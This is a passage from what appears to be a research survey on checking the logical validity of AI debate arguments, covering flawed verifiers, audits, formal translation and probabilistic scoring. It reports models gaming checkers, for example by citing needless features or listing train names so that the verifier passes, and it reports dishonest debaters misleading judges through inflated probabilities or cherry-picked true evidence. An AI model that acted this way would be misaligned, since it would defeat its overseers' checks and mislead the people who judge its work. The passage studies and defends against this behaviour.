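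One of the flawed checks tested whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. It did not penalise irrelevant citations, so citing nearly everything was a safe way to pass. The model learned to do this in training, and in one late explanation it cited eight features when three determined the decision. In the first run, the trained model scored 0.94 on the flawed check, while its true score had fallen from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the exact check raised the true score to 0.87 on average.

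If a cited-premise check has no minimality rule, a debater could exploit the same weakness by citing the whole problem for every claim. The size of the harm is uncertain, though. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with other software and models, the flawed check still did worse than the exact one in all ten runs, but by 0.02 to 0.10 instead of about 0.2.

They recommend testing a checker before training on it. The experimenter runs it on pairs of texts of known quality and measures its error rate, which is how often it scores the worse text higher, with a tie counting as half an error. A check that looked only at the allow-or-block decision had an error rate of 50%, no better than chance. The check that rewarded excess citations had an error rate of 21%.

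The edited speeches about Fae are a small test of this kind. A provability check catches only the invented premise. The other four pairs count as half an error each, so its error rate is (4 × ½)/5 = 40%, which should worry anyone planning to use it as a reward. A strict cited-premise check ranks all five pairs correctly. But these pairs cover only five faults, so the test should also include padding, excess citations and sentences designed to confuse the parser.

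At the same error rate in this test, checkers that were too generous did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that were too strict. The repeat experiments also showed more damage from generous checkers, but they didn't support a precise ratio. For training, it therefore seems safer to reject a claim that the parser can't read. But debaters will then learn to write like the templates, so we will learn less from the experiment about ordinary argument.

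Researchers want to know whether competing for a judge's approval teaches models to argue validly. If models are also rewarded for validity, a rise in valid arguments can't settle this, even with a perfect checker, because the added reward could have caused the rise. Leaving validity out of the reward avoids this problem, but it lets debaters keep winning with invalid arguments, even though rewarding validity might prevent many of those wins.

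### A second checker and audits by hand

An experimenter can use one checker for the reward and keep another for measurement. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) shows how well this can work. Models had to find a rule that explains why some toy trains go east and others west, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The basic checker tested only whether the rule gave the right direction for the trains in the problem, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

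The second checker renamed the trains and cars and tested the same rule again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names doesn't. Helff and colleagues trained one copy of a model with each checker. The copy trained on the basic checker increasingly passed it while failing the second. The copy trained on the second checker showed almost no such gap.

A debate experimenter could use the same trick, renaming the categories in both the problem and the speech. If the labels change, the parser is reacting to particular words. But renaming would not reveal a repair that the parser silently makes in both versions, and a second checker built on the same parser would repeat its mistakes. Even the members of Zhou's panel, which came from different companies, shared blind spots. The held-out checker should therefore translate speeches by a different method, for example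 from hand-checked markup if the training checker uses a rewriter.

More data from the training checker can't replace outside evidence. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this for any fixed checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers. Suppose a checker accepts only correct answers in one world and some wrong answers in another, but gives the same labels in both. Training then proceeds the same way and leaves the same record in both worlds, so no analysis of that record can show which world we are in.

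Checking some accepted answers by other means can correct training that exploits gaps in the checker. In a small test by Moya and colleagues, a model had to replace a string of digits according to given rules, but the checker looked only at the last two. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers checked whether a random quarter of the accepted answers were truly correct and used the results to correct the training, correctness rose to 95.2%. The task was very simple and had one obvious shortcut. Their guarantee also requires these extra checks to represent the errors the model makes, which is harder when debaters can find many small gaps.

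For debates, the audit would mean reading accepted arguments by hand. If a trick appears in a share f of them, a random sample of n includes at least one example with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n. For a 95% chance of finding the trick, the reader needs 59 arguments if it appears in 5% of them, and about 300 if it appears in 1%. These figures assume the reader recognises the trick on sight. A trick that is rare in the first week can be common in the third, so one audit at the start is not enough.

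If the experimenter uses the audits to correct training, they become part of the reward, and fresh audits are needed to measure the result. The held-out checker can also lose its independence, even if no debater is ever rewarded for its score. Someone who tries ten training methods and keeps the one with the best held-out score is selecting partly for errors the checker misses. The reported rate of valid arguments should therefore come from new debates, with hand labels that played no part in choosing the method.

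## Arguments outside template language

A checker for PrOntoQA problems has a complete list of premises and a grammar that parses them exactly. A checker for a debate about whether schools should ban junk food has neither. The debaters bring their own facts, leave out assumptions they expect the judge to share, and argue about what is likely or desirable as well as what follows logically.

Most attempts to check such arguments use a language model to translate the text into logical formulas, then test the inferences with either a solver or another prompt to a model. A solver makes no mistakes in logic, but it tests the formulas as written, even where they mistranslate the text. A model can infer what a clumsy translation was meant to say, but it may also overlook a gap in the argument.

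### Scoring a debate by its derivable claims

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InspireDebate*, rate debates on six dimensions. Four concern delivery and relevance, one is the share of factual claims that a web search supports, and one is logical validity. For logical validity, a model converts the reasoning in each round into first-order logic, and the score is the share of the resulting claims that can be derived:

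S = Σᵢ Σⱼ v(FOLᵢⱼ) / Σᵢ Nᵢ

Here Nᵢ is the number of claims in round i, FOLᵢⱼ is the formula for the j-th claim in that round, and v is 1 if the formula can be derived and 0 if not. A debater who makes five claims in each of four rounds scores 0.75 if 15 of the 20 claims can be derived.

A language model, not a solver, decides what can be derived. It is prompted to label each conclusion true, false or unknown, to name the rules it used, and to follow the English if the English and the formulas disagree. This protects debaters from bad translations, but the label is therefore not strictly a test of the formula.

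Debater A's speech about Fae would probably do well under this method. The method has no list of premises to compare against, so it would count the invented rule that no mammal is herbivorous as one of A's premises, and A's conclusion follows from that rule.

Wang and colleagues had three people with debating experience rate both sides of 100 debates. The logical validity score correlated at 0.34 with their ratings, so it accounts for about 12% of the variation. The correlation was 0.45 for emotional appeal and 0.64 for all six dimensions together. People may reward things other than logic, so the low correlation doesn't prove that the logic check is wrong, but it gives little reason to trust the score on a single debate.

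The automatic scores look better when averaged by model. Ten models debated each other on 100 topics, and human raters also scored each model's logical validity. The human and automatic rankings differ only in the order of the bottom two models. However, better models tend to be better at everything, so a measure of general quality could produce the same ranking. A training experiment raises the same doubt. A model rewarded only for logical validity scored 0.655 on the factual and logical dimensions combined, and one rewarded only for emotional appeal scored 0.650.

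*R-Debater* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser notation to find weaknesses in an opponent's case. Three separate prompts have a language model turn the opponent's speeches into relations such as Cause(A,B), Supports(A,B) and Contrast(A,B), link these into a chain of reasoning, and look for flaws such as contradictions and unsupported assumptions. The method uses no theorem prover, and it isn't clear what one could prove, because the notation has no rules for what follows from Supports(A,B).

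In one debate, the opponent argues that young employees who question company culture will only cause disorder. The system reports a false dichotomy and calls "Questioning → Disorder" invalid. But this is a claim about cause and effect, not an inference, so it can't be invalid, though it may well be false. A debater could still use the report to write a good rebuttal, but an experimenter who counted the claim as an invalid step would be counting a disagreement about facts as a reasoning error.

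Li and colleagues grade their system with the scoring method from *InspireDebate*. On logic, GPT-4o scores 0.940 without any help and 0.997 as part of R-Debater. Because even the unaided model scores close to the maximum, the results are of little use for judging which speeches are better reasoned.

### An unstated premise

Wang and colleagues illustrate their method with roughly this argument: junk food harms students' health, and schools have a duty to look after their students, so schools should ban junk food.

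H(x) stands for "x harms students' health", D for "schools have a duty to look after their students" and B(x) for "schools should ban x". The speech gives H(junk food) and D as reasons for B(junk food). A strict checker rejects this step, so the argument scores 0 out of 1. The step is invalid because both reasons could be true and the conclusion false, for example if schools could meet their duty better by teaching nutrition.

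A charitable checker adds the premise that the debater seems to have in mind:

∀x (H(x) ∧ D → B(x))

In words, if schools have this duty, they should ban anything that harms students' health. The conclusion now follows, so the same speech scores 1 out of 1.

The formal version of the worked example in *InspireDebate* charitably includes a premise the speech doesn't state, that anything causing health issues should be banned, without marking it as added. The model also marks a second conclusion as true, that schools' responsibility for health implies a ban, and treats the premise about responsibility as support for it. But the ban already follows from the other two premises, and a cited-premise check would have caught that the premise about responsibility isn't needed.

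The added premise is also hard to believe, since it implies that schools should ban football if players get injured. A more plausible premise would be that schools should ban harmful things when a ban would work and have few downsides. But the debater doesn't claim that a ban would do either, so this premise leaves the argument incomplete. The checker has to add either an implausible premise that completes the argument or a plausible one that doesn't.

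Without some limit on which premises the checker may add, every argument passes. For any reasons p and any conclusion c, the checker can add "if p, then c", and c follows. The other side's argument, that students should learn to choose for themselves and so schools should not ban junk food, would also score 1 out of 1. On a PrOntoQA problem, two contradictory answers can't both have fully valid arguments, but this guarantee is lost once the checker can supply premises to both sides.

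*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) deals with enthymemes, which are arguments that leave some statements out. It defines the task as finding missing statements that, together with the stated premises, entail the conclusion. It treats entailment as "only a mechanical completeness check" and uses argumentation schemes, which are common patterns of reasoning such as arguing from consequences, to limit what can be added. This rules out arbitrary additions, but an argument can fit a scheme and still have a false premise.

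*VeriCoT* uses a model to supply premises and a solver to test each step, and a response passes only if every step passes. It checks Claude 3.5 Sonnet's reasoning on synthetic logic problems (ProofWriter), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and tax law questions (SARA).

| Dataset | Pass, no premises added | Pass, premises added | Correct answers, all responses | Correct answers, responses that pass with added premises |
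|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 3.3% | 45.2% | 75.8% | 94.1% |
| BioASQ | 2.9% | 25.3% | 81.4% | 84.3% |
| SARA | 0.6% | 15.2% | 80.0% | 87.0% |

Adding premises multiplies the pass rate by 9 to 25. Most of the added premises are probably harmless. In one example, the response infers that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 because he was born in 2005, and the system adds the rule that connects age and year of birth. But a separate model judged that only 77–81% of the common-sense premises were necessary for the step they supported.

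A pass is also weaker evidence that a response is correct outside synthetic problems. On ProofWriter, responses that pass are correct 18 percentage points more often than responses in general, but on the biomedical questions the difference is only 3 points.

Asking the speaker for the missing premise seems fairest in a debate, because the opponent can then attack it. *LogicTrack* already does this with a model reasoning alone. But a debater might choose a premise that looks more innocuous than it is, so it would be useful to compare it with one proposed independently. *Multi-Agent LLM Debate Unveils the Premise Left Unsaid* (Ku, Shin and colleagues, 2025) found that two models discussing the candidate premises choose the right one more often than one model alone. The models did worse when forced to defend assigned positions, which suggests leaving the choice to models with no side in the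 debate.

Several systems already automate the whole process. In *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, Feng and Hunter (2026) use a language model to write the missing premise, a parser to turn the sentences into logic and a solver to test the result. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) uses a model to add implicit premises where needed, then code to test validity and remove premises the conclusion doesn't need. A model also separately checks whether the reconstruction is faithful to the original, which matters for debates because a valid reconstruction may be a better argument than the one the debater made.

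If the checker can't translate or prove a step, it is safer to record "not verified" than "invalid". *Prove What You Can* leaves out such steps without counting the omission against the model, and reports whether a response is fully, partly or not at all validated. With pass rates as low as 0.6%, treating every failure as a fallacy would mark nearly all ordinary reasoning as invalid.

### How often translation goes wrong

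*Beyond Compilation* (2026) measures the gap between how many formulas are well formed and how many have the right meaning. In the system it studies most closely, which translates statements into Lean, 87.2% of translations compile but only 57.7% are faithful to the original. Based on human labels, real translation errors account for 23.8 percentage points of this 29.5-point gap, and the rest comes from the model judge being too strict or from other causes. Across eight systems, the gap ranges from 1.3 to 29.5 points.

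Giving the system Lean's error messages improved both figures, but nearly half of the extra translations that compiled were unfaithful. A debate checker that retries until the solver accepts its input could also produce unfaithful translations.

Kim and colleagues give an example in which a translation error hides an unstated premise. The argument infers that the United States won the most medals at the last summer Olympics from the premise that it won the most in Tokyo. It also needs the premise that those Olympics were held in Tokyo. DeepSeek-R1 translated "in Tokyo" as "at the last Olympics", which made the premise identical to the conclusion. Its reasoning included a remark that this would make the theorem trivial. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, failed to find a proof and added the conclusion as an axiom, but then reported the answer as uncertain. The checks detected the added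 axiom but missed the mistranslation.

*Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) reports more encouraging results. It finds that conversational models, including o3-mini and two Qwen3 models, translate into first-order logic well and have a real grasp of the logic of single sentences. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the other evidence, because a debate speech contains many sentences that must all use the same vocabulary. A model that translates 95% of statements correctly, with independent errors, would get every statement in a 12-statement speech right only about 54% of the time (0.95^12).

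*LOGICPO* (2025) estimates errors of meaning by translating the formulas back into English and scoring the result's similarity to the original. This would probably catch a missing fact but may not catch a reversed rule, because "every rodent is a mammal" and "every mammal is a rodent" contain the same words.

### Writing the logic alongside the prose

A debater could avoid some of these errors by writing its own formulas next to its explanation, as Chen and colleagues trained a model to do. A right answer earns their model a reward of 1 if a prover verifies every step, but only 0.3 if some steps fail.

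Leaving the proofs to a solver makes the task feasible for a fairly small model with 7 billion parameters. When the researchers asked for complete Lean proofs instead, few compiled, and those that did often relied on a single automatic command that had little to do with the written reasoning.

The training also helped on harder problems of the same type. On a more difficult test set, a GPT model rated 56% of the responses sound, compared with 12% after training on answers alone. The method also worked on knights-and-knaves puzzles. After training on puzzles with three to seven people, 81% of responses to puzzles with eight people were sound, compared with 48% after training on answers alone.

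These problems all have definite answers, and the main dataset supplies formal versions of its premises. A debater discussing junk food would have to decide what counts as harm before writing H(x), and the opponent might define it differently. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* lowers the reward when a model's formal premises contradict each other or allow more than one answer. That is a good test for a puzzle, but a faithful translation of an open question should often allow more than one answer.

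Chen and colleagues also warn that the formal statements may not cover everything in the explanation. A response can therefore pass every formal check and still contain unsound reasoning in its prose, which is the part a debate judge is likely to read.

### Disputes that logic does not settle

In the debate about junk food, both sides can accept every inference and still disagree about whether preventing harm matters more than freedom of choice. A checker can help by showing which premises each side needs, but it can't determine which ones the judge should accept.

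Arguments about probability are harder to represent. Suppose that most students who eat junk food every day gain weight, and Sam eats it every day. We can reasonably expect Sam to gain weight, but the conclusion doesn't follow deductively. If we then learn that Sam trains as a rower for three hours a day, the expectation may no longer be reasonable. In deductive logic, however, an extra premise can never make a valid inference invalid. Translating "most" as "every" would let the argument pass a validity check, but it would replace a plausible premise with a false one.

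Probabilities also change what it means to win. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe a claim that has a 98% chance of being true. An honest debater says 98%, and a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the winner is whoever gave the higher probability to what turns out to be the truth, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. They propose a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities instead. Under the logarithmic rule, for example, each debater receives the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome:

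honest: 0.98 ln 0.98 + 0.02 ln 0.02 ≈ −0.098

dishonest: 0.98 ln 0.9999 + 0.02 ln 0.0001 ≈ −0.184

The honest debater now does better on average, because the dishonest one loses so much when the rare failure happens. A validity check would treat the two debaters alike, since neither one's number follows from any premise.

Debaters can also mislead with true statements. Suppose five equally good studies examine school bans, and two find that the bans improve health. A debater who cites only those two can quote both correctly and draw only valid conclusions, yet still mislead the judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that a judge may verify the right claim while the debater steers how the judge interprets the evidence. A step-by-step checker won't catch what the speech leaves out.

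### Simulated debates without words

An argument can also be so long that no one can find its flaw. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument that both sides know is wrong, but neither knows which step fails.

Some researchers propose studying large arguments without language. In their simulations, each claim is a node in a graph, and the links represent how strongly the judge thinks one claim bears on another. The debaters take turns revealing claims. The judge then calculates the probability of the disputed claim from the revealed part of the graph, and the experimenter compares this with the probability calculated from the whole graph.

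Suppose the judge starts at even odds. Three independent claims each double the odds of the disputed answer, and four others each halve them. A judge who saw all seven would end at odds of 2³/2⁴ = 1/2, or a probability of 33%. If each side has time to reveal only two claims, these four cancel out and the judge stays at 50%, an error that comes entirely from the claims nobody raised.

These simulations can be much larger than any problem that people could check, and they take little compute to run. The researchers have tried the approach on a simulated community of mathematicians, using models with fewer than 10,000 parameters, which they trained dozens of times within minutes. A search through about 4,000 ways of rewarding the simulated mathematicians found one that worked better than those the researchers had designed by hand. The version for debate is still a proposal. It depends on realistic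 graphs, because a protocol might work well only when related arguments cluster together.

A simulated debater can't write fluently, misquote a premise or make a fallacy sound convincing. The judge also calculates correctly from its own opinions about how the claims are related, so if it wrongly believes that one claim supports another, the simulation treats that belief as true. The method can therefore test whether a protocol brings out the important claims, but not whether judges recognise a bad inference in prose.

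### Do results on proof tasks carry over?

Proof tasks test judges on bad inferences under easy conditions, because all the premises are visible and the sentences are short, with one intended meaning each. A judge that accepts "every rodent is a mammal, so this mammal is a rodent" seems unlikely to catch the same mistake in a long speech about economics, where it also has to work out what the speaker is assuming.

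But template problems may be too easy or too strange to predict much about ordinary arguments. A strong judge can solve them and ignore the debate. The invented category names also keep readers from using the background knowledge that often helps them spot a bad argument in real life. Someone who loses track of zumpuses and dumpuses may immediately see what is wrong with "all nurses work in hospitals, and my brother works in a hospital, so he is a nurse".

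Skill at finding errors may not transfer between subjects either. The models that Sun and colleagues tested did much better on mathematics than on logic, although the logic solutions were longer.

Failure on proof tasks seems more informative than success. A judge that misses reversed rules with both real and invented category names probably has a general weakness, while catching them shows only that the judge can do so when nothing is missing or ambiguous.

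Experimenters could test this by changing one thing at a time. Debaters could first argue about the same proof tasks in their own words, which would change only the language and keep the premises and answers known. The same judges could then assess arguments about ordinary subjects, with the errors marked by experts, as in *FindTheFlaws*. If the judges who do best on proofs also do best on prose, proof tasks are useful for choosing judges, even if scores are lower on prose.

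This would take more judges than most debate experiments use. With ten judges, an observed correlation of 0.6 between the two sets of scores would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.89, which is compatible with no relationship. With thirty judges, the interval would run from about 0.31 to 0.79.
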